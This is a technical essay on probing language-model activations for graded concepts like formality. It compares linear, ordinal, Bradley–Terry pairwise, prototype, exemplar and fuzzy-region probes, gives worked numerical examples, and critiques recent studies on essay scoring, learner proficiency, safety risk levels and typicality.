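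Chi and colleagues measured agreement with the human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises errors by the square of their size. Probes on Llama 2 7B averaged 0.652 across the assignments, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they trained a separate probe for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and reported whichever did best on the test essays. If a thousand equally good heads had independent random errors of 0.02 in their test scores, the best would look about 0.06 better than it was, which is as large as the reported advantage. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because all the heads scored the same essays and their errors are therefore not independent.

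Leaving one assignment out of the training data raised the kappa for spelling and punctuation on another assignment by 23 per cent, so training on more rated texts does not always improve a probe. Probes with a hidden layer averaged 0.587, lower than the linear probes. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents essay quality linearly, but the more flexible probes may have overfitted the seven training assignments.

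Chi and colleagues also extended the difference in means to more than two scores. They subtracted the mean activation for each score from the mean for every higher score and summed the differences. With five scores, the means get weights of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If each score has the same number of essays, the resulting direction is the same as the first partial least squares direction. For traits such as content, these directions differed considerably between assignments, which is a reason to doubt that one "quality of content" direction would work for all of them.

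### When a straight line is the wrong model

A linear probe can predict a quantity well even if the activations follow a curve. Suppose that rising formality moves the activation at a steady rate around part of a circle, with texts spread evenly along the way. The best linear probe then gives these results:

| Path of the activations | R² | Order of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Half a circle | 0.99 | Correct throughout |
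| Three quarters of a circle | 0.90 | Reversed in the top and bottom sixths |
| Full circle | 0.61 | Reversed in the top and bottom quarters |

On the half circle, the probe measures formality almost perfectly, but steering halfway along the straight line between the two ends leads to the centre of the circle, where there are no texts. On three quarters of a circle, the probe still has a high R² of 0.90, but it gives the most formal text the same output as a text two thirds of the way up the scale.

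This also limits what a comparison with non-linear probes can show. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe with a hidden layer raised R² for world places only from 0.91 to 0.93. They concluded that the model represents location linearly, or at least that a linear probe can extract it. The comparison supports the weaker conclusion, since a non-linear probe could gain only 0.01 on the half circle, even though the half circle is curved.

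In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a curve of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next one matched the distribution. As the mean rose from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a curved path. A probe that separated lists with means of 300 and 350 also worked on neighbouring pairs of means, but did worse on pairs further along the curve.

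They then tried to change the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, the predictions spread far too widely. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when they followed the curve through the average activations for the means in between. The experiment covers only numerical lists, and Sarfati and colleagues note that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

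With graded ratings, a researcher can check for such a curve when probing for formality, by computing one difference in means between casual and middling texts and another between middling and very formal ones. The two directions have a cosine similarity near 1, apart from sampling error, if the path is straight, and are at right angles if it is the half circle. If the directions differ but the probe's outputs still rise with the ratings, a single linear probe is good enough for measurement, and only steering needs to follow the curve. If the outputs start to fall near either end, the researcher needs separate probes for different parts of the scale, or a non-linear one, and enough rated texts in each part to train them.

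## Ordinal and pairwise probes

Ridge regression assumes that formality increases as much from a rating of 1 to 2 as from 4 to 5, but annotators may not use the scale that way. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal regression in human–computer interaction research, describes this assumption as a key cause of errors in the analysis of ordered answers. Treating the five ratings as separate classes, each with its own weight vector, ignores their order and usually leads to too many parameters, as *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) points out. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, five classes need about 20,000 parameters. An ordinal probe needs 4,100 and uses the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps.

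### One direction with several cut-offs

The standard ordinal model is the cumulative-link model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh described in 1980. It assumes that an annotator who reads a text perceives an amount of formality w·h + e, where e is a random error with a logistic distribution. The annotator's scale has cut-offs θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θ_(K−1), and the annotator answers k if the perceived amount lies between θ_(k−1) and θ_k. The answer y is therefore k or lower whenever e ≤ θ_k − w·h. A logistic error falls below any value x with probability σ(x), so

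P(y ≤ k) = σ(θ_k − w·h)

Training finds w and the cut-offs together. The probability of a single category is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities. Suppose that there are four categories, with cut-offs at −1, 0.5 and 2, and that a text has a score w·h of 1. The cumulative probabilities are σ(−2) = 0.12, σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and σ(1) = 0.73, which gives the middle row of this table:

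| w·h | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

With two categories there is only one cut-off, and the model is ordinary logistic regression.

An ordinal probe handles a rating scale that is too short better than least squares does, because the top category has no upper limit. The probe can score a royal charter much higher than a business contract with the same top rating, since a higher score only raises the predicted probability of the top category.

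### Testing for parallel slopes

The model uses the same w at every cut-off. The log-odds of a rating above k are w·h − θ_k, so raising w·h by 1 multiplies the odds of exceeding each cut-off by about 2.7. Statisticians call using the same w the parallel-slopes assumption, because the log-odds for the different cut-offs form parallel lines when plotted against w·h. The assumption fails if careful spelling separates the 1s from the 2s but elevated vocabulary separates the 4s from the 5s.

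To test the assumption of parallel slopes, a researcher can fit a separate binary probe at each cut-off (1 against 2 to 5, then 1 and 2 against 3 to 5, and so on) and compare their directions. If the slopes are parallel, probes at two different cut-offs should be about as similar as two probes at the same cut-off. The two probes in each comparison should be fitted on different random halves of the data, because shared noise makes directions look more alike. The outer cut-offs also need their own baseline, since few texts lie beyond them and so their directions are noisier.

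A single direction can work for every cut-off even when the separate probes point in different directions. In the earlier example, the probes for a low and a high cut-off were at right angles, yet a direction that weighted spelling and vocabulary equally put every text in the right order. It is therefore worth comparing predictions as well as directions. If the shared direction divides held-out texts at each cut-off about as well as the separate probes do, the researcher loses little by keeping it.

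Separate probes can also produce contradictory probabilities. One might give a text a 60 per cent chance of a rating above 3 while another gives it a 65 per cent chance of a rating above 4. A shared direction with ordered cut-offs makes this impossible.

### Weighted kappa

The formula for quadratic weighted kappa, which Chi and colleagues used for essay scores, is

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

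where both sums run over all pairs of levels. O_ij is the share of texts that the annotators put at level i and the probe at level j. E_ij is the share one would expect by chance, which is the annotators' share of texts at level i times the probe's share at level j.

Suppose five texts have levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A probe that predicts 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 gets only one right, but its mean squared error is 0.8, compared with 4 expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.80. A probe that predicts 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1 gets three right, but its kappa is −0.60 because it swaps the two extremes.

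### Language proficiency

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) compares an ordinal probe with four other kinds. The probes used activations from seven embedding models on 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a level on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, and the researchers merged the top two levels. One test held out a fifth of the essays, mixed across collections, and the other held out one whole collection at a time.

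The table gives the kappas for the largest Qwen3 model, each from the best layer:

| Probe on Qwen3-8B | Held-out essays from the same mixture | Unseen collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.692 | 0.458 |
| Logistic regression, unordered classes | 0.728 | 0.447 |
| Hidden layer, predicts a number | 0.726 | 0.512 |
| Hidden layer, predicts a class | 0.740 | 0.473 |
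| Baseline: essay, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report that the mean kappa over all models, probes and layers fell from 0.587 to 0.379 when the probes were applied to unseen collections, although the means in their table for those collections average 0.36. Even using 0.379, the probes' average lead over the length baseline shrank from 0.14 to 0.04.

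The ordinal probe did better than ridge regression on unseen collections in four of the seven models, but this count is weak evidence. The table's ordinal and logistic rows are identical for the smallest model, Gemma-0.3B, which may be an error, and the same two rows share several values for Llama-8B. Without these two models, the ordinal probe did better in three of five.

Ordinal labels therefore did not remove the confounding. An ordinal probe can learn that the step from B1 to B2 is larger than the step from A1 to A2, but its labels do not distinguish proficiency from the language or essay topic correlated with it. Differences between collections account for about 17 per cent of the variance in levels, as calculated from the number of essays at each level. A probe that detects the collection can use these differences in the first test but not in the second.

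Part of the fall may come from kappa itself, which is lower when the levels are less spread out. In the Italian collection, all but 31 of the 806 essays are A2 or B1, so the levels have a variance of 0.33, compared with 1.21 in the whole mixture. If a probe's predictions had the same mean and variance as the human levels and a mean squared error of 0.6, its kappa would be 0.75 on the mixture but only 0.08 on the Italian essays.

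The collections also assigned their levels in different ways. Three raters graded the Arabic essays, and the rounded average became the level. One Portuguese collection used the level of the course the learner was attending. For one of the English collections, 37 judges compared essays in pairs, and the resulting ranking was converted into levels. So a probe could have the right direction and still put its cut-offs in the wrong places for a new collection. Kappa can't distinguish a wrong direction from misplaced cut-offs, but a rank correlation within each unseen collection could. If the ranking is good, a researcher can keep w and refit the four cut-offs on a few graded essays.

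### Risk levels made from disagreement

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, had more success with an ordinal probe, though on models already trained for the task. They fine-tuned vision-language models to sort content into five levels of risk, then froze the weights and trained a cumulative-link probe on the hidden states. The probe learns the lowest cut-off and the gap between each cut-off and the next. It passes each gap through ln(1 + e^x), which is always positive, so the cut-offs stay in order.

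The probe also produces a continuous risk score. If μ is the expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, the score is

100 × (μ − 1) / (K − 1)

In the four-category example, the text with w·h = 1 has an expected level of 2.77 and would score 59.

The five levels for requests and responses come from three automatic safety classifiers. If all three give the same label, safe or unsafe, the content goes to one of the two end levels. Otherwise, it goes to one of the three middle levels. A middle level may therefore contain both clear but moderate risks and content that is hard to judge. When people compared pairs of items from different levels, they agreed with the order of the levels in 71 per cent of cases, called the pair a tie in 18 per cent and reversed the order in 11 per cent.

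In another check, people assigned levels to 600 items. The probe's predictions agreed with these levels better than the labels did (weighted kappa of 0.81 versus 0.73), probably because the probe averaged out some of the classifiers' individual mistakes. Small differences in the probe's scores still mean little. When two items were less than 5 points apart, people agreed with the order of the scores in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent when the gap was at least 50 points.

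Wang and colleagues also report that training on five levels gave better results than binary training, even on benchmarks that only label content as safe or unsafe. They retrained the whole network, so the gain might be smaller for a probe alone.

### Ordered structure in activations

An ordinal probe with a single direction works best if the network arranges the levels along a line. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for such lines in seven image networks. They fitted a linear regression for each attribute and measured the rank correlation on held-out images. For age, the average was 0.77 on one dataset and 0.86 on another, and a non-linear probe raised these figures by only 0.01 to 0.02. On a single set of photographs, the correlation was 0.80 for how far a head tilts up or down but 0.43 for how far it turns left or right. Fine-tuning the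 networks raised the second figure to 0.97, so the photographs contained the information even though the original embeddings did not encode it linearly.

Language models that also process images may encode ordered information that their answers don't reflect. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to give a digit for a person's age group, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the decade of a photograph or its aesthetic quality. Linear probes on the hidden states reached rank correlations of up to 0.938 and were 16 to 77 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

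The largest gap is on the eye-disease task, where Gemma-4 was right 14 per cent of the time and the probe 91 per cent. But 73 per cent of those images show no disease, so always answering "none" would be right 73 per cent of the time, and a prompt that explained the scale raised Gemma-4's accuracy to 83 per cent. On the photograph task, where the decades are equally common, the same kind of prompt still left a gap of 41 points. The results do not establish that a single direction encodes the order, because the probes treat the levels as unordered classes and Li and colleagues chose the best layer for the rank correlations on test data.

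Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' output weights, on the grounds that only about 1 per cent of the squared length of the probes' ordinal direction lies in the space spanned by the weights for the digits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that space has only five to eight dimensions, and a random direction in an activation with 4,096 entries would have only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its squared length there.

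A network can also learn to arrange items in order along a line when its training data contain only comparisons. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order of 10 to 20 items, such as A before B and B before C. As the networks learned to order distant pairs as well, their vectors for the items moved onto a line. With 15 items, position along the main axis correlated with rank at 0.96. The networks were also more confident about items further apart, as people and animals are. The arrangement was temporary, and these results come from the point in training when the networks did best on distant pairs.

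Singh then examined digits, months and words for size in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Position along one of the main axes had a correlation of 0.81 with order for digits, but only 0.41 for months. This may be because months form a cycle, which a line cannot represent, but with only 12 items a correlation of 0.41 could also be chance. The directions for the three sets were nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence that the model has no general direction for "more", because with so few items in each set and over a thousand entries in the activation, the directions would probably look unrelated anyway.

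Studies of this kind often average the activations for each level, then check whether the averages lie on a line. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) cautions that averages on a line do not show that individual activations lie near it. If half of the texts rated 3 for formality had activations like those of casual texts and half like those of formal ones, their average would be in the middle of the line, even though none of their individual activations were there.

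### Comparisons instead of ratings

Annotators may find it easier to say which of two texts is more formal than to rate each one. Comparisons also remove one source of disagreement, because an annotator who rates everything a point too high will still put two texts in the same order as everyone else. Comparisons don't help when annotators care about different facets of formality.

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It gives each text i a score λ_i and assumes that

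P(i beats j) = σ(λ_i − λ_j)

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses this model to place texts on scales such as the negativity of political advertisements. If a newsletter, a memo and a treaty have formality scores of 0, 0.4 and 3, annotators should judge the memo more formal than the newsletter 60 per cent of the time, and the treaty more formal than the memo 93 per cent of the time. A fitting program finds the scores that make the observed judgements most likely. As with binary labels, more consistent annotators produce larger gaps between the scores of the same texts.

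Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 texts form 499,500 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a small subset of pairs. It cites earlier work in which Bradley–Terry did about as well as counting wins when all the comparisons were available, and slightly better when some were missing. A likely reason is that a win count ignores the strength of the opponents, so it underrates texts compared mostly with high-ranking ones. The chosen pairs must link all the texts, directly or through other texts. A text that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, so some penalty on large scores is usually necessary.

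Best–worst scaling gets more information from each answer than pairwise comparison does. An annotator sees four texts and picks the most and the least formal. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. A text's score is usually the share of its appearances in which it was picked as most formal minus the share in which it was picked as least formal. A text that appears in eight sets and is picked as most formal in five and least formal in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

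### A probe trained on differences

A researcher can use the resulting scores as targets for a regression probe, or skip this step and train the probe on the comparisons. Replacing λ_i with w·h_i in the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(i beats j) = σ(w·(h_i − h_j))

This is logistic regression on the difference between two activations, without a constant. Once trained, the probe can score a single text as w·h.

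Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, tested pairwise probes on 13 language models. The probes had to pick the more positive of two emotions, the more moral of two actions or the larger of two numbers. An older method assigns each item to whichever of two fixed groups its activation is closer to. On emotions, the pairwise probes averaged 94 per cent accuracy, only about one percentage point more than the older method. On numbers, they averaged 83 per cent against 75. Emotions divide naturally into positive and negative, but a number such as 6 belongs in neither a "larger" nor a "smaller" group, because it is larger than 1 and smaller than 10.

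Each emotion or action pair combined one item from each group, so the pairs contained no more information than binary labels. A dataset for a probe meant to track degree should also include pairs from the same side of any likely cut-off, such as a treaty and a business letter. Tang and colleagues also put both items in one prompt, so the activation for the second item could reflect its comparison with the first. Running the network on each text separately is safer when a score should depend on that text alone.

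Like contrast pairs, comparisons can reduce confounding, because whatever the two texts share cancels out. A natural next experiment for language proficiency would therefore be to train only on pairs from the same collection. This would not remove confounds within a collection, such as harder topics for more advanced learners.

### No zero point and no cut-off

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 7 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore choose a zero point by convention, for example by making the scores add up to zero, as *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) explains. A zero score then means "average for this collection". In a collection of royal proclamations, half may have negative scores even though none is informal. Training a pairwise probe likewise provides no basis for choosing a particular score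 as the cut-off for "formal".

Direct judgements of a few texts can supply the missing cut-off. Suppose ten annotators say whether each of 30 texts is formal, and the texts cover the full range of the probe's scores. Fitting a logistic curve to their votes gives the score at which half the annotators would say yes. If the annotators rate the texts on a five-point scale instead, a cumulative-link model with the score w·h as its only input gives four cut-offs without changing the direction learned from the comparisons.

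## Probe designs suggested by prototype, exemplar and fuzzy-set theories

Most of the probes described so far measure how far an activation lies along one direction. Psychological theories of concepts use other quantities, such as an item's similarity to an average member or to remembered examples. Researchers can also compute these from activations, and one of the resulting probes is already in common use.

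### The nearest prototype

Suppose that the prototype of formal texts is their mean activation, μ₁, and the prototype of casual texts is theirs, μ₀. On prototype theory, a text with activation h then counts as formal if it is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. Expanding the two squared distances gives

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

Subtracting the squared distance to μ₁ from the squared distance to μ₀ cancels the ‖h‖² terms and leaves 2s·(h − m), where s = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference in means and m is the midpoint between the prototypes. This function is linear in h and equals zero at the midpoint, so the difference in means with a cut-off there is exactly a nearest-prototype classifier. For example, with prototypes μ₀ = (0, 0) and μ₁ = (4, 2), a text at (3, 1) has squared distances of 10 and 2. Their difference is 8, which matches 2s·(h − m).

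Psychologists usually convert distances into probabilities. In the prototype models that Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, fitted to human judgements, similarity falls exponentially with squared distance, and the probability of choosing a category depends on its share of the total similarity. With two categories and equal weight on every entry of the activation, this becomes

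P(formal) = σ(2γ s·(h − m))

where γ controls how decisively people choose the closer prototype. This is a logistic probe whose direction is fixed at the difference in means. Giving some entries more weight changes the direction but keeps the probe linear, provided both categories use the same weights. If each category has its own weights, the boundary curves.

Nearest-prototype classification works well on at least some language-model activations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3-70B with 24 object descriptions and their matching words, followed by a new description. They recorded the activation from which the model predicts the missing word, for 962 objects in 23 categories such as animals and food. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest mean activation, calculated without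 that object, was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for static word vectors.

### Scores that keep rising and similarities that peak

The nearest-prototype rule and the linear probe classify texts identically, but the linear score does not measure similarity to the formal prototype. In the next table, the casual prototype is at 0 on a line and the formal prototype is at 4. Similarity to the formal prototype is exp(−(x − 4)²/8), and κ is Braun's measure of position, which is −1 at the casual mean and 1 at the formal mean.

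| Text | Position x | Linear score κ | Similarity to the formal prototype | Share of total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 0 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Newsletter | 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Business letter | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Contract | 6 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Treaty | 8 | 3 | 0.14 | above 0.99 |

The treaty and the chat message are equally unlike the average formal text, yet the treaty has the highest linear score. It also has the highest share of total similarity, because it is even less like a casual text than like a formal one. Only the similarity to a single prototype peaks at that prototype and falls off in both directions.

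A score that keeps rising suits concepts whose best examples are extremes, such as diet food, where the ideal has no calories. Formality and danger are mostly of this kind. A peaked score suits a concept like "bird", since an animal does not become a better example of a bird by differing more and more from mammals. It is also useful for finding typical formal texts rather than the most formal ones.

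Measuring a text's similarity to one prototype is harder than judging which of two prototypes it is closer to. Suppose the activations for formal texts vary around their mean with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 independent directions. Their squared distance from the mean then averages 4,096 and varies by about 90 from text to text. A difference of 4 units in formality adds only 16, which is hard to detect against that irrelevant variation. Most of the variation cancels when a researcher compares the text's distances to two prototypes. A peaked probe therefore needs either a few well-chosen directions or a learned weight for each entry of the activation.

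### Choosing the negatives

"Casual" may have a prototype of its own, but "not about medicine" covers recipes, chemistry papers and love letters, which have little in common. Hampton's threshold model avoids this problem because it needs no prototype for the negative class. A difference-in-means probe uses the mean of the negative examples, which depends on which negatives are chosen.

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for medical content and one for technical language. The positives are equal numbers of patients' posts at (3, 0) and medical papers at (3, 4), so their mean is (3, 2). The table gives s·(h − m) for four texts and three sets of negatives. The probe classifies a text as about medicine if this value is positive.

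| Negatives | Direction s | Patient's post | Medical paper | Chemistry paper (0, 4) | Recipe (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | −6.5 |
| Chemistry papers | (3, −2) | 10.5 | 2.5 | −6.5 | 1.5 |
| Half of each | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The probe misclassifies the chemistry paper as medicine when trained with recipes as negatives, and the recipe as medicine when trained with chemistry papers as negatives. Both probes classify their training texts perfectly, so a test on held-out texts from the same sources would not reveal the problem.

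Mixing the negatives works here because it matches the amount of technical language in the two groups. The mean of the mixed negatives is hardly a prototype, since it lies at (0, 2), where there are no texts. The negatives are better understood as specifying a comparison. Random texts, like the random photographs in TCAV, yield a direction from the average text towards the concept, and that direction includes whatever else distinguishes the positives from the average. Repeating the procedure with fresh random examples, as Kim and colleagues did, shows how much the direction depends on the sample, but not how much it depends on the collection the sample came from.

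Xu and colleagues' 91 per cent result does not test this, because every object belonged to one of 23 categories, each with its own mean. A more relevant test would be to train the same probe separately against several sets of negatives and compare the resulting directions.

### Remembered examples

Exemplar theory does without prototypes. In the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986, people compare an item with every category member they remember and add up the similarities. Applied to activations, the summed similarity of a text to the positives is

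S₁(h) = Σ exp(−β‖h − h_j‖²)

where h_j is the activation of positive example j and β controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The sum over the negatives is S₀, and the probe's output is S₁/(S₁ + S₀). Nosofsky's model also has attention weights, which let differences on some dimensions count for more.

When β is very large, the closest example dominates the sums, and the probe becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. When β is very small, exp(−βd) is close to 1 − βd, so each sum depends only on the average squared distance to the examples, which equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an exemplar probe with a small β therefore ranks texts in the same order as the difference in means. Choosing β on held-out data is one way to test whether prototype or exemplar theory fits better.

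Exemplar probes are most useful when a concept consists of scattered clusters. For example, if two positives lie at −3 and 3 on a line and two negatives both lie at 0, each group has a mean of 0, so the difference in means provides no direction. With β = 0.25, the exemplar probe outputs 0.83 at either positive and 0.10 at the negatives. Some everyday categories may resemble this example. According to *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), members of broad categories such as furniture share so few concrete attributes that one prototype summarises them poorly, while narrower categories are more coherent. An exemplar probe might therefore help more with "furniture" than with "chair".

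Battleday and colleagues compared prototype and exemplar models on activations from image networks, using the human judgements in CIFAR-10H. In laboratory experiments with simple artificial shapes, exemplar models had usually fitted people's choices better. On the photographs, prototype models with adjustable weights did about as well, and the best of them predicted people's second most common answer 2 per cent more often than the exemplar model did. The results depended far more on which activations were used than on the type of model.

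One reason may be that two of the networks learned to sort these categories with linear boundaries, which favours prototypes. But the theories also did about equally well on raw pixels, which are not designed to make categories linearly separable. Simulations by Battleday and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions matters. With few dimensions and complicated categories, exemplar models pulled ahead of prototype models as the number of examples grew. With many dimensions, the two did equally well. The clusters at −3 and 3 are on opposite sides of the negatives only because the example has one dimension. If the clusters are at (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the negatives at (0, 0), a straight line separates the clusters from the negatives.

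Xu and colleagues also report that a nearest-neighbour rule did about as well as category means on the Llama-3 activations. So researchers have tried both prototype and exemplar probes on networks, but on nouns and photographs rather than on formality or danger. An exemplar probe must also store every training activation, and it has no single direction for steering.

### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a space of qualities such as hue and size. He argues that natural concepts form convex regions, in which every point on the straight line between two members is also a member. Nearest-prototype rules divide a space into convex regions. A linear probe does too, since each side of a flat boundary is convex.

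The theory's prediction that concepts occupy convex regions can be tested, because the region a network assigns to a concept need not be convex. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, took pairs of activations from the same class and chose ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They fed each point through the remaining layers and recorded how often the network still chose that class. In a second test, they connected each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the shortest paths between members of a class stayed inside it. They ran both tests on networks for images, sound, movement, blood cells and text. For text, the classes were the topics of newsgroup posts.

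The classes were much more convex than random labels, and training a network on the labels generally increased their convexity. Some of this convexity is guaranteed, because the classifier is linear in the last layer and the classes must therefore be convex there. Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before this training were easier to recognise afterwards. They call the association strong, but the correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 explain only about 5 per cent of the variance.

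Convexity is another reason to be careful with negatives. If "about medicine" is a bounded region, texts on other subjects surround it, so "not about medicine" cannot be convex. A linear probe nevertheless treats each as half of the space. A linear probe also cannot test convexity, because the midpoint between any two activations it classifies as formal will always be classified as formal too.

Gärdenfors's regions have sharp edges. In 2013, the philosopher Igor Douven and colleagues added borderline cases by allowing each concept several equally good prototypes. Choosing one prototype per concept sets a boundary, and an item is borderline if its classification depends on the choice. For example, if casual texts have prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 on a formality scale and formal texts have them at 6, 7 and 8, the nine possible pairs have midpoints between 3 and 5, so texts in that range are borderline.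 A text at 4.2 counts as formal for six of the nine pairs, which one could read as a degree of formality of 0.67.

A probe could imitate this by computing many differences in means from small random groups of clear examples and recording the share that classify a text as formal. This is an inference from the theory, not an established method. The share would also depend on group size, because larger groups have more stable means and so produce a narrower borderline zone.

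### Fuzzy regions and "formal and dangerous"

Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, give Gärdenfors's regions gradual edges. They define a fuzzy concept as a membership function c, like Zadeh's, with the extra condition that

c(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ c(z)^p · c(z′)^(1−p)

for any two points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1. If two texts are formal to degrees 0.9 and 0.4, a text halfway between them must be formal to a degree of at least √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Membership may rise steadily or have a single peak, but it cannot dip between two peaks. The output of a logistic probe always meets this condition. An exemplar probe's output may not, since it can be high in two separate clusters and low between them.

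Shaikh and colleagues trained a network to place simple images of coloured shapes in a space with separate dimensions for colour, size, shape and position. They use a membership function that peaks at the mean, exp(−(z − μ)²/2σ²). After training, "red" had a mean of 0.83 and a σ of about 0.17 on the colour dimension. An image at 0.60 is therefore red to a degree of 0.39, and so is an image at 1.06, on the other side of the peak.

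The training labels were unordered names such as "small", "medium" and "large", but the network tended to place "medium" between the other two. When Shaikh and colleagues used more colours, the network arranged them in rainbow order. Labels without degrees can thus produce an ordered scale if the inputs vary continuously, though the evidence comes from selected training runs on toy images. The network also learned its space and the concepts together, so the results do not show that an existing language model contains such regions.

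A probe trained on graded membership judgements instead of hard labels can output degrees of membership directly. Combining two such probes for a concept like "formal and dangerous" requires a rule. Zadeh's rule takes the smaller degree, while Shaikh and colleagues multiply the degrees for different dimensions.

| Text | Formal | Dangerous | Smaller degree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notice about a faulty heater | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
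| Work email about a gas smell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The two rules rank these texts differently, so human ratings of "formal and dangerous" could show which rule fits better. The rules also differ in whether a high degree of one property can make up for a low degree of the other. If danger stays at 0.5, raising formality from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the product from 0.25 to 0.45 but leaves the smaller degree at 0.5. Neither rule applies to ratings of how good an example something is, as the striped apple showed.

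A single linear probe is in principle a poor choice for "formal or dangerous", because the union of two convex regions may not be convex. Running a separate probe for each concept and taking the larger output avoids this problem.

These rules for combining probes are untested, and there is some evidence that networks do not combine concepts so simply. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a short list of active features. They found that some of a noun's features disappeared when they added adjectives. If concepts added up, "yellow shovel" would keep all the features of "shovel", which it still is, and gain those of "yellow". This evidence is about lists of features rather than degrees of membership, so it does not rule out either formula.

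### Whether language models follow human typicality

Similarity-based probes are more attractive if language models arrange category members as people do, with robins nearer the centre of "bird" than penguins. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this on more than 40 models with 1,049 items from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. When they grouped the items by their vectors, the groups matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared each item's cosine similarity to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", with people's typicality ratings. With the models' input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older model that does not generate text, and below 0.15 for most modern generative models.

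Bolik and colleagues again found that ordinary activations agreed only weakly with typicality ratings. The overlap between an item's sparse features and those of its category name was essentially uncorrelated with the ratings. This result comes mainly from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M.

These results count less against prototype probes than they seem to, because the activation for the word "bird" is not the average activation of birds. Shani and colleagues also did not train a probe on typicality ratings, so the model could encode typicality in a form that cosine similarity misses. Tests that use a model's probabilities have a different weakness. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the link between probability and typicality depends strongly on the category and the type of model, and notes that people rarely write anything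 as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird".

Directions between categories have done better. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), projections onto difference vectors between categories of plausibility predicted people's classifications of events better than the model's own probabilities did. Xu and colleagues subtracted the activation for one extreme from the activation for the other, such as ant from whale for animal size, and used the difference to rank the items in between. Across 52 combinations of category and property, including size, speed and danger, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and the method's success did not depend on the most extreme items. But the prompt asked the model to rate each item and gave the two extremes as examples, so the activations may partly contain the answer the model was about to give.

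Both results can be right because Xu and colleagues measured degree and Shani and colleagues measured typicality. A model may encode how large a whale is without encoding how good an example of a mammal it is. Shani and colleagues also found that the input vectors tracked typicality better than the layers that best separated categories. A researcher who picks a layer by its AUROC on binary labels may therefore pick a poor one for measuring typicality.

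Theories of human categorization suggest good candidate probes but give little reason to prefer one over another. A direct comparison would use the same activations to compute a linear score, the similarity to the mean of the positive examples, and the summed similarity to individual examples. It would then test each score against held-out ratings of degree and typicality. For formality, the two kinds of rating should diverge most on texts like treaties, so the test set needs many such texts.
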